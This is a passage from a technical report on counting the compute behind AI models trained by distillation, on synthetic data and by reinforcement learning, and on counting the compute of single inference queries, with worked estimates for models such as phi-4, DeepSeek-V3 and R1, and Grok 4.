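It is just as unclear whether Casper and colleagues' exemption would apply. Kimi K2.5 is an open model, but in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot said that Cursor accessed it through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". If Cursor paid only for hosting, the weights could still qualify as a free resource, and Cursor would report only its own compute. If the payment also covered the right to use the model, Cursor would have to include the base model's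 compute. Including it would change whether Composer 2's total exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP only if the lower estimate of the base is correct.

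## Attributing compute for distillation and synthetic data

Cursor built its models on another developer's weights. A developer that starts from random weights can still draw on an earlier model by training on its outputs, which is called distillation. The earlier model is the teacher and the new one is the student. Synthetic data is the broader term for any training data that a model generated.

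Epoch AI divides the compute behind a distilled model into three parts, and Erben and colleagues do the same for synthetic data:

- Student's training: 6 × student's active parameters × tokens the student processed
- Generation: 2 × teacher's active parameters × tokens the teacher generated, including discarded samples
- Teacher's training: 6 × teacher's active parameters × tokens the teacher processed in its own training

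Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token because the teacher needs only a forward pass. The teacher also has to read its instructions and any source text, which takes the same compute per token. This adds little when a short question leads to a long answer, but it roughly doubles the total when a model rewrites a web page at its original length.

### One sample kept in ten

Suppose a teacher model has 200 billion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. The student has 20 billion active parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, 500 billion of them generated by the teacher. The developer kept one in ten of the teacher's samples, so the teacher generated 5 trillion tokens in all.

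- Student's training: 6 × (20 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Generation: 2 × (200 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Teacher's training: 6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The synthetic text makes up only 5% of the student's training data, yet generating it took more operations than training the student. Counting only the samples that the developer kept would give 2 × 10²³ FLOP for generation, a tenth of the actual figure.

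A short formula shows when generation is large enough to matter. For the synthetic part of the data:

generation ÷ training on it = teacher's parameters ÷ (3 × student's parameters × share kept × epochs)

In the example, the ratio is 200 ÷ (3 × 20 × 0.1 × 1), or about 33. If the student read the same text ten times, the ratio would fall to about 3.3.

Erben and colleagues argue that it is impossible to assign a consistent amount of compute to each sample because developers discard different shares of the answers they generate. One may keep the best of 10 and another the best of 100. This is a serious obstacle for an outsider who has only the finished dataset, but the developer can avoid it by logging every token the teacher generates.

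### Text and output probabilities

A teacher's text gives the student one token at each position. The teacher can also supply output probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which it calculates from raw scores called logits. To get them, the developer runs the teacher on the student's training text, so the FLOP per training token is 6 × the student's parameters plus 2 × the teacher's. There are no samples to discard, but the teacher has to process every token the student learns from in this way. Running the teacher on all 10 trillion tokens in the example would take 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice as much as generating the text.

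A developer can save the teacher's output probabilities and reuse them for several epochs, but they take up a lot of storage. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the full set is about 100,000 numbers for every token of text. If the developer instead runs the teacher alongside the student, the teacher repeats its forward passes in every epoch, and the compute count has to include all of them.

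Some fine-tuning methods use a saved copy of the model in a similar way. Erben and colleagues estimate the compute for Tülu 405B, a version of Llama 3.1 405B that the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned on pairs of better and worse answers. The copy's forward passes raise the compute from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. Over 150 million tokens, this stage used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model.

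### Phi-4

Pre-training Microsoft's phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, on about 10 trillion tokens took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that generating the model's synthetic data took about 25% as much compute, or 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI doesn't show the calculation, and it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case because so much of the training data was synthetic.

The 25% estimate can be checked by calculating the size it implies for the teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published that size. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) gives about 400 billion synthetic tokens, counting each token once. The estimate therefore implies about 260 billion active parameters if Microsoft kept everything GPT-4o generated, or about 130 billion if it kept half.

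Microsoft discarded some of the text it generated. The developers had a model answer each collected question several times, then dropped the question as too easy if all the answers agreed, or as too hard or ambiguous if none did. They also had models criticise and rewrite their own answers. In one post-training stage, they looked for single tokens that sharply changed the chance of a correct solution. To illustrate the method, they sampled 529 completions after each token of one GPT-4o answer. The resulting training examples differ by one token each, so a count of the text Microsoft kept would miss nearly all of the compute used in this search.

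Repeated data can cause the opposite error. According to Abdin and colleagues, 40% of phi-4's pre-training tokens came from 290 billion tokens of synthetic text, used 13.8 times. Another 15% came from 290 billion tokens of rewritten web pages, used 5.2 times. The student therefore processed 5.5 trillion tokens from these sources, but the teacher had to generate only 580 billion. Putting 5.5 trillion into the generation formula would make the result 9.5 times too high. The 580 billion exceeds the 400 billion given elsewhere in the phi-4 report, perhaps because the lower figure leaves out some of the rewritten pages. If the teacher generated 580 billion tokens and none were discarded, Epoch AI's 25% figure implies a teacher with about 180 billion active parameters.

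### Llama 4 and Trinity Large

Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models by distilling them from a larger one called Behemoth, whose training compute Epoch AI estimates at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI describes one of the smaller models, Maverick, as "codistilled", meaning that it learned from Behemoth while Behemoth was still training. This makes the three-part division less clear, because Behemoth's training already included a forward pass on each token, about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, and the same passes could supply Maverick's training targets with almost no extra compute. An estimator who listed these passes under both generation and the teacher's training could count up to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP twice.

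The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for it: about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 800 billion of code. The generator is less well documented than the data. If it had as many active parameters as Trinity Large, writing those tokens would take about 16% as much compute as training the model. Reading the web and multilingual text to be rephrased would raise the total to about 31%.

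The generator may have been much smaller. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports generating over a trillion tokens of rephrased web text and finding no additional benefit from generators with more than 1 billion parameters. Writing Trinity Large's 8.3 trillion synthetic tokens would take 1.7 × 10²² FLOP with a 1-billion-parameter generator and 1.7 × 10²⁴ with one that has 100 billion active parameters. An outsider who knows the token count but not the generator can therefore misestimate the compute by a factor of 100. The result for rephrasing may not apply to data such as phi-4's, where the teacher had to solve problems instead of rewording text.

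### Filtering, scoring and rewriting

Developers also use models to choose and clean training data. The compute is 2 × the scoring model's active parameters × the tokens it reads, including tokens in text that the developer then rejects. In the earlier example, using the teacher to score all 5 trillion generated tokens would add another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A scorer with 1 billion parameters would add 10²² FLOP.

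Phi-4's developers kept this compute low by having a language model label about a million examples and training small classifiers on the labels. If the labeller had 200 billion active parameters and processed 2,000 tokens per example, the labelling would have taken 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Using the same model to process 10 trillion tokens of web text would take 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly five times the compute used to pre-train phi-4.

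The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company SKT, describes model-based quality filters, a model that extracts text from PDF files, and a system that scores documents by difficulty. The finished corpus has 8.2 trillion tokens. If one scorer with 1 billion parameters processed ten tokens for every one that SKT kept, the scoring would take 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

Epoch AI warns that current rules for counting compute don't neatly cover cases like Kimi K2, for which Moonshot used models to create practice environments, including tools, tasks and scoring rules. The compute is calculated the same way for any use of a model, but it is harder to decide which uses to attribute to which trained model, since a developer can reuse a filter or an environment for years.

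### Whether the teacher counts

| Convention | Example total (FLOP) | How a developer could lower the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Spend more on generation and less on training |
| Plus generation of kept samples | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | Generate many samples and keep few |
| Plus all generation | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | Spend more on training the teacher |
| Plus the teacher's training | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | Use an open model as the teacher, if the rule exempts it |

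For ordinary synthetic text, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the compute used to train the student. They argue that the text can be reused to train other models, much like text written by people, and that it is hard to tell from a dataset which model wrote it. They add that counting generation would treat a company that makes its own data differently from one that buys it. They acknowledge that the EU AI Act's recital supports counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. Their convention also sets no limit on how much compute a developer can leave out. The example student would stay at 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP even if the teacher had generated 500 trillion tokens.

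When a student learns from a teacher's output probabilities, Erben and colleagues would count the teacher's forward passes but not the training of a teacher whose weights stay fixed. They consider such outputs specific to the student and hard to reuse. That is true when the student's own answers determine what the teacher processes, but when the text is fixed, the teacher's probabilities don't depend on the student, and another student with the same vocabulary could learn from them. A developer could also avoid the rule by having the teacher write text instead.

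Casper and colleagues would count the compute used to train the teacher, because the student's capabilities depend on it. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Counting the teacher's training would make DistilBERT's total about 34 times as large.

Their exemption for free, open resources weakens this rule. Two students could learn from the same amount of text written by equally large teachers, and only the one whose teacher was closed would inherit the teacher's training compute. The inherited compute also doesn't depend on how much of the teacher's text the student learns from. The example student would inherit 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP whether it learned from 5 trillion of the teacher's tokens or from a thousand. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to divide a teacher's compute according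 to how much it improved the student.

Pistillo and Villalobos worry that a developer could train a teacher above a legal threshold, never release it, and sell a student that falls below the threshold. They suggest regulating any student whose teacher exceeds the threshold, or lowering the threshold about tenfold for distilled models. The second proposal would put the EU's threshold for distilled models at 10²⁴ FLOP, which the example student would exceed through its own training. The tenfold figure is the top of their range and comes partly from differences in model size. In the experiments they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. The first proposal works only if regulators find out about the unreleased teacher, and it would not cover students of a teacher trained to just below the threshold.

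Epoch AI leaves open whether a small model's total compute should include the training of a larger model that generated its data. Its estimates exclude synthetic data generation, so a small model's entry in its database may cover only part of the compute used to produce the model. Separate figures for training the small model, generating its data and training the larger model let readers apply whichever convention they need.

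### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3 as a model whose published cost of under $6 million excludes the cost of an expensive teacher model. They write that its development relied heavily on distillation from DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's more powerful reasoning model.

DeepSeek's papers support only part of this. Its report on V3 describes using a model from the R1 series to write reasoning examples for post-training. But DeepSeek trained the R1 it released in January 2025 starting from V3's pre-trained weights, so the teacher must have been an earlier model in the series. Distillation from R1 also doesn't account for V3's pre-training, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

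Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a sister model of R1, took about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute. On that estimate, V3 and an R1-type model together come to 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding their separate totals would give about 7.3 × 10²⁴, because V3's pre-training would be counted twice.

Generating the examples probably added very little compute. If the teacher had the same 37 billion active parameters as V3 and wrote 100 billion tokens, generating them would have taken 7.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2% of V3's pre-training. Casper and colleagues are right that the published cost excludes the teacher, but whether the actual cost was "much greater", as they conclude, depends on what it took to train the earlier model.

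### Outputs from another company's model

A developer that buys outputs from another company's model knows how many tokens it received, but usually not the teacher model's active parameters or training compute. Its own chip logs don't cover the teacher, which ran on someone else's hardware. UltraFeedback, a public dataset for fine-tuning, contains answers from 17 models, and Erben and colleagues note that many are closed, with undisclosed compute.

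Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates based on context and the market price of compute. Such estimates are still affected by uncertainty about the teacher's size. If the teacher could have between 50 and 500 billion active parameters, the estimate of generation compute spans a factor of ten, and uncertainty about the number of tokens widens that range.

Some developers may have taken other companies' model outputs without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Its evidence includes internet addresses and account records. Anthropic also has a stake, since it argues that such copying strengthens the case for American chip export controls. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had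 harvested outputs from its models, according to Just Security, an online journal on law and security.

Anthropic gives no token counts or model sizes, so any compute estimate has to assume both. With 5,000 tokens per exchange, including the prompt, and 200 billion active parameters, each exchange takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP:

| Company | Exchanges | Generation compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 3 × 10²⁰ |
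| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 6.8 × 10²¹ |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Total | over 16 million | 3.3 × 10²² |

With 1,000 tokens per exchange and 50 billion parameters, the total falls to 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. With 20,000 tokens and 500 billion parameters, it rises to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute. MiniMax's exchanges may have been longer than average, because Anthropic describes them as coding and tool use, which often require the model to read a lot of material. DeepSeek used some of its exchanges to have Claude grade answers, which would have required little new text.

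The compute used to train the teacher would be far larger than any of these figures. Outputs taken through fraudulent accounts are not open resources, so under Casper and colleagues' approach the teacher's compute would presumably count. The low end of Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If DeepSeek's exchanges were with a model trained with that much compute, counting it would put any student trained on those exchanges above the EU's threshold, although generating the outputs took only about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

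## Measuring compute in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data and must generate more at every step because its answers change as it learns. The chips also process each answer several times. Each token therefore takes more than the 6N operations of ordinary training, and published formulas range from 8N to 14N.

### One training step

A step begins with a batch of questions. The model generates several answers to each one, called rollouts. A program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If N is the model's active parameters and D is the number of tokens in all the rollouts, the operations are:

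- **Generating the rollouts: 2ND.** Each token takes one forward pass.
- **Scoring them: close to zero, or 2N_rD.** A program that checks a maths answer or tests a piece of code does almost no work on the AI chips. A reward model, which is a network trained to judge answers, has to read every token with its own N_r parameters.
- **Running a reference model: 2ND.** Many developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model and penalise the new version for drifting too far from it. The copy needs a forward pass on every rollout.
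- **Updating the model: 6ND.** This is the usual forward and backward pass. The forward pass from generation can't be reused, because the software that generates text doesn't keep the intermediate results that a backward pass needs.

With a program as the scorer, the total is 10ND. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, needs nothing more, because it compares each answer's score with the average for the same question. The older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) also trains a critic, a network that predicts how well an unfinished answer will turn out. A critic with N_c parameters needs its own forward and backward passes, which add 6N_cD. The full formula is:

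C = (2N + 2N + 6N + 2N_r + 6N_c) × D

An estimator drops the terms that a method doesn't use. If the developer trains on each rollout more than once, the estimator multiplies the 6N and 6N_c terms by the number of passes. The update also needs the probabilities that the model gave its tokens when it generated them. Software that recalculates these probabilities instead of saving them adds another 2N.

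The formula covers running the reward model but not training it, which is a separate stage that the European Commission's guidelines exclude from the legal count.

### Two routes to 8ND

Two papers from 2026 put GRPO at 8ND, but they count different things. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) count 2ND for generation and 6ND for the update, which is right for their runs because they trained without a reference model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) count 2ND for a forward pass, 2ND for the reference model and 4ND for the backward pass. Their formula includes only one forward pass through the model being trained, but generating an answer and learning from it take one each. The complete figure for their set-up is 10ND, so 8ND is 20% too low. Their PPO formula omits the same pass and should be 16ND instead of 14ND.

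*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes all the parts and gets 10ND, or 8ND without a reference model. None of the three papers includes a reward model. Shen and colleagues and Limozin and colleagues did not use one because they scored answers with programs.

The papers also define D differently. Shen and colleagues include the question's tokens in every rollout, while Limozin and colleagues count only the answers. Including the questions would raise the totals by a larger percentage for methods with shorter answers, although Limozin and colleagues say it would scale every total proportionally. A 300-token question adds 14% to the 2,200-token answers of one method they tested and 7% to the 4,200-token answers of another.

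A larger error comes from the term "batch size", which can mean the number of questions or the number of answers. Gan and Isola compared GRPO with a much simpler method, in which they changed a model's weights at random 5,000 times, tested each version on 200 examples and kept the best 50. This method has no backward passes, so it takes 2 operations per parameter per token. The 5,000 × 200 answers therefore take 2.0 million operations per parameter for each token of answer length.

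One comparison of methods that include GRPO and random search reports giving every method the same number of operations. For GRPO, it lists 200 steps, a batch size of 1,024 and 8 answers per question. If 1,024 is the number of questions, the paper's formula gives 13.1 million operations, more than six times the budget for random search. If it is the number of answers, the result is 1.6 million, which is close to that budget, so the second reading is probably right. When two estimates of a reinforcement learning run differ by exactly the number of answers per question, the likely cause is that one counts the batch size in questions and the other in answers.

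### A run with 7 billion parameters

Limozin and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, on worked solutions. They then ran 50 steps of reinforcement learning, with 128 questions per step, 8 answers per question and an average of 4,200 tokens per answer:

50 × 128 × 8 × 4,200 ≈ 2.15 × 10⁸ tokens

8 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2.15 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The fine-tuning took 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, for a total of 3.6 × 10¹⁹. The same 50 steps would have taken more with other methods:

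| Set-up | Formula | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Update only, generation forgotten | 6ND | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| As run | 8ND | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| With a reference model | 10ND | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| With a reward model of the same size as well | 12ND | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| With a critic of the same size as well | 18ND | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ |

The choice of method changes the result by a factor of about two, but the number of steps can matter much more. Limozin and colleagues also ran a standard schedule of 500 steps, which takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP if the answers are as long as in the 50-step run. The 500-step run used ten times the compute but scored only 1.4 points higher on average on their mathematics tests (57.0 against 55.6 for the 50-step run, which used a higher learning rate). Test scores are therefore a very poor guide to how much reinforcement learning a developer did.

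### Answers that never reach the update

The formula assumes that the model learns from every token it generates. Developers often discard some answers first. If all the answers to a question are wrong, or all are right, GRPO has no difference to learn from. Some versions filter out such questions, including one that Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) used in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*. An estimate then needs two token counts:

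C = 2N × D(generated) + 8N × D(trained on)

For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes 2N operations, and the reference model and the update take another 8N. If a developer discards half of its rollouts after scoring them, and the discarded rollouts skip those later steps, the run takes 6N operations per generated token, or 12N per token used in the update. Multiplying the number of generated tokens by 10N therefore overestimates compute by 67%, while multiplying the number of tokens used in the update by 10N underestimates it by 17%.

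Hard questions make the gap much wider. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, started from correct answers to hard problems, which they got by sampling a model until it succeeded. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, it generates 1,000 answers on average for each one that the developer keeps. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 4,000 tokens per answer, that takes 6.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per kept answer, while counting only the final dataset would give 6.4 × 10¹³. Setlur and colleagues included this sampling when they compared their method with alternatives, and their method still reached the same training score as the strongest alternative with half the compute.

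Limozin and colleagues also left out the compute that DeepSeek-R1 used to write the 46,000 worked solutions for their fine-tuning. With 37 billion active parameters, DeepSeek-R1 needed about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to write them, slightly more than the whole 50-step reinforcement learning stage. Including this raises the total from 3.6 to 5.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Their comparison of methods still holds because every method used the same solutions, but the lower figure understates the compute behind the model.

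### Why chip-hours mislead here

Operation counts and chip-hour estimates usually agree within a factor of two for pre-training. They can differ far more for reinforcement learning, mainly because generation is slow. The model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the parameters from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic. Processing many answers together helps, but most of the chip's arithmetic capacity is still idle during generation.

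Suppose generation runs at 5% utilization and all the other passes at 35%. For a 10ND run, the chip-time is proportional to:

- Generation: 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40
- Reference model and update: 8 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 23

Generation accounts for 20% of the operations but 64% of the chip-time, and overall utilization is 16%. An outsider who estimated compute from GPU-hours, assuming the usual 40% utilization, would get a figure 2.5 times too high.

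Waiting lowers utilization further. A model learning to write software or use a browser has to pause while a test runs or a page loads, usually on CPUs. If it writes 10,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second and makes 40 tool calls of 5 seconds each, the rollout takes 400 seconds, and the model spends half of that time waiting. The chips can work on other rollouts in the meantime, but each paused rollout takes up memory. One very long rollout can also delay the next update for the whole batch.

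Shen and colleagues give enough detail to calculate an extreme case. They report that 2,000 steps with a 50-million-parameter model took about 160 hours on Nvidia H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. Each step had 256 questions and 8 answers per question. If every rollout had been 3,072 tokens long, the limit they set for an answer, the run would have taken:

10 × (47.3 × 10⁶) × (2,000 × 256 × 8 × 3,072) ≈ 6.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

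At peak, the chips could have performed 5.7 × 10²⁰ operations in that time, so utilization was about 1%, and probably lower because most answers would have been shorter than the limit. A model this small can't keep a modern chip busy. A large one would do better, but assuming 40% utilization would have overstated this run's compute by a factor of about 40. Shen and colleagues measured compute in FLOP rather than time because time also depends on how well the software runs each stage.

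When a developer reports GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, a utilization of 10 to 30% is a safer guess than the range for pre-training. This is a judgement based on the arithmetic above, because large developers rarely publish measured utilization.

### DeepSeek's hours and Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to pre-train its base model. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* (2025) that it used 101,000 H800-hours for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 to create fine-tuning data. It put the cost of all 147,000 hours at $294,000.

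These hours are too few for Epoch AI's estimate. At the FP16 peak, the chips could have performed at most

101,000 × 3,600 s × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ≈ 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP

in the time that R1-Zero took. The estimate implies a utilization of 184%, or 92% if all the arithmetic had been in FP8. At 10 to 30% of the FP16 peak, the run took 3.6 × 10²² to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 1 to 3% of the base model's pre-training. The original estimate was therefore probably too high by a factor of at least six. Epoch AI had to guess how many answers the model generated and how long they were, and errors in those two guesses multiply.

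The correction also lowers the combined total for DeepSeek-V3 and an R1-type model from 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3.4 × 10²⁴. The total doesn't include DeepSeek's earlier experiments.

### How large the share has become

The available figures for post-training compute are hard to compare:

| Model | Compute after pre-training, relative to pre-training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | About 1% | Erben and colleagues' estimate |
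| R1-Zero, 2025 | 1–3% | DeepSeek's GPU-hours |
| Grok 4, 2025 | About 100% | xAI's description |
| Composer 2.5, 2026 | Up to 570% | Cursor's 85% share of the total |

Cursor's figure includes continued pre-training as well as reinforcement learning, and Cursor does not disclose the unit. Some sources report reinforcement learning compute as a share of total compute, while others report it as a ratio to pre-training compute. A model that uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training has a ratio of 100% but a share of 50%.

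When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said that it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's totals of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok-3 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. If xAI had started from a base model that took as much compute as Grok-3 and then doubled that compute, the total would be about 9 × 10²⁶. The base model may have taken less compute than the Grok-3 estimate suggests, or xAI may have been comparing chip-time, in which case the reinforcement learning took fewer operations than the pre-training.

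The shift to post-training also explains how GPT-5 could have used less training compute than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI got better results by putting more post-training into a smaller model than by continuing to enlarge the pre-training run. Reinforcement learning takes about 10N operations per rollout token, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times the compute for the same answers. If a developer pre-trains a model with a tenth of the compute used to pre-train its predecessor, and uses the same amount again for reinforcement learning, the total is a fifth of the predecessor's pre-training compute.

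In 2025, Epoch AI wrote that the compute used to train reasoning models was growing tenfold every three to five months. OpenAI had said, for example, that it used ten times as much compute to train o3 as o1, released about four months earlier. Tenfold every five months is about 250-fold a year, while total training compute grows about fivefold a year. At those rates, reinforcement learning would go from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in about 14 months, after which it couldn't grow much faster than developers' total budgets.

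If xAI's statement is right, Grok 4 had already reached that point. If half of its 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP went to reinforcement learning, tenfold growth every five months would have produced a run of 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by October 2026, about 100 times the total that the fivefold trend gives for a record model in mid-2026. The rate therefore almost certainly fell. Developers have since published too little to show the current rate, so the 2025 rate is a poor basis for estimating the compute of a 2026 model.

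### Dividing a budget between the two stages

In July 2026, Shen and colleagues tested how much of a fixed budget should go to reinforcement learning. They used chess because running the tests on large language models would be extremely expensive. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, with each move written as four tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on lists of possible continuations, which served as reasoning, and ran reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

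The main experiment had 36 combinations of model size and pre-training compute. It covered four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, each with 1,000 to 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning. For each total compute budget, the researchers looked for the split between pre-training and reinforcement learning whose model solved the most puzzles on the first attempt. With small budgets, the best split put nearly all the compute into pre-training. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

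They then fitted a formula to the results:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C_RL ÷ 10²⁰)

L is the model's prediction error after pre-training, T is the number of pre-training tokens and C_RL is the reinforcement learning compute. The first term is the score at 10²⁰ FLOP of reinforcement learning, and g is the gain from each further tenfold increase. Models with a lower prediction error scored higher, and those pre-trained on more tokens improved faster. Under the formula, the best share for reinforcement learning is about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter model.

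The benefit of reinforcement learning depends on how success is measured. When models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, reinforcement learning barely helped the larger ones, and extra pre-training often helped more. Ding and colleagues found a similar limit on mathematics problems. With a 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning alone reached about 71.5 points within 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and then levelled off, while long fine-tuning on worked solutions reached 76.9.

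The 20 to 28% range is weak evidence about frontier models. The largest budget in the fitted calculation was 10²¹ FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold, and predictions for the 680-million-parameter model were noticeably worse when Shen and colleagues fitted the formula without it. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and saw the same link between pre-training and later gains, but they didn't use that model to find the best division. They say their numbers should not be read as predictions for language models.

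The percentages also depend on the counting formula. Using 8ND instead of 10ND for the same runs lowers reinforcement learning's share from 28% to 24%. If reinforcement learning ran at 16% utilization and pre-training at 35%, 28% of the operations would take 46% of the GPU-hours, so a developer who pays by the hour would probably do best with less reinforcement learning than the study's figures suggest.

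## Measuring the compute of a single query

Answering a user's question takes only forward passes, like writing a rollout in reinforcement learning. For a prompt of P tokens and an answer of G tokens, from a model with N active parameters:

C ≈ 2N × (P + G)

This count is usually accurate enough, but two queries with the same number of operations can occupy the chips for very different times. Measuring a query therefore requires both its FLOP and its chip-seconds.

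### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The model processes a query in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. During decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

In each layer, attention uses two lists of numbers, called the key and the value, from every earlier token. Serving software stores these lists in a KV cache. Without the cache, the chips would have to rerun the model on the entire text for each new token, and writing 500 tokens after a 500-token prompt would mean processing about 375,000 tokens instead of 1,000.

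Attending to the stored tokens takes some arithmetic that the short formula leaves out. For a model with L layers of width d:

- Prefill: 2NP + 2LdP²
- Decoding: 2NG + 4LdG × (P + G/2)

The prefill formula assumes that the software skips attention to later tokens. For a dense model with 100 billion parameters in 55 layers of width 12,288, attention adds about 7% to the prefill compute for a 10,000-token prompt and 68% for a 100,000-token prompt. The longer prompt is ten times as long but takes 16 times as many operations. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimates a similar increase in energy, from about 2.4 watt-hours for a 10,000-token prompt to almost 40 for a 100,000-token one. Developers who offer contexts of a million tokens or more have almost certainly found forms of attention that take less compute, so the formula's squared term is probably too high for their models.

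Software can also keep the cache from one query to the next. If many queries begin with the same instructions, the chips process that text once, and P in the formula should count only the tokens not already in the cache. A 10,000-token prompt with 9,000 cached tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP on the 100-billion-parameter model instead of 2 × 10¹⁵. Query logs should therefore record cached tokens separately, as Yang and Armour (2026) did when they tested 86 open models for *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes*.

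Speculative decoding changes the count in the other direction. A small draft model guesses the next k tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass. If it accepts a of them on average, each round produces a + 1 tokens:

FLOP per token = (2N × (k + 1) + 2N_draft × k) ÷ (a + 1)

Speculative decoding saves chip-time but not operations. Suppose a draft model with 5 billion parameters guesses four tokens at a time and the 100-billion-parameter main model accepts 2.5 of them on average. Each token then takes about 3.0 × 10¹¹ FLOP, 49% more than the usual 2 × 10¹¹, because the main model also processes the guesses it rejects. Epoch AI treats the technique as a possible saving and leaves it out of its estimate.

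### Why memory sets the pace

Memory slows decoding here just as it slows rollouts, because the chips have to read the parameters again for every token. Batching many users' queries lets one read serve all of them, without changing the number of operations per query. For a dense model, memory speed limits utilization during decoding to about:

2 × queries in the batch × memory speed ÷ (bytes per parameter × peak FLOP/s)

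An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory. With 8-bit (one-byte) parameters, a single query can use at most 0.7% of the chip's peak FP16 throughput, and reaching 10% takes a batch of about 15. These figures don't depend on the size of the model or the number of chips.

In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a 27-billion-parameter model on two Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 cards, one request at a time, and got about 48 tokens per second. That speed requires 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or roughly 0.1% of the peak of two H100s, while the cards read 2.6 trillion bytes of parameters per second. Lowering the power limit from 600 to 400 watts per card didn't change the speed, as one would expect if memory bandwidth was the limit.

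Long answers force smaller batches, because the KV cache of every query in the batch has to fit in memory. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, could fit 512 chat queries at once on one Nvidia B200 running Qwen 3 32B, but only 128 queries that required long reasoning. Batching is also less efficient for mixture-of-experts models, because different queries use different experts. For two such models, Yang and Armour estimate that each decoding step used between 27% and 97% of all the experts when 14 to 131 queries were running. The chips then read far more parameters than the active ones in the formula.

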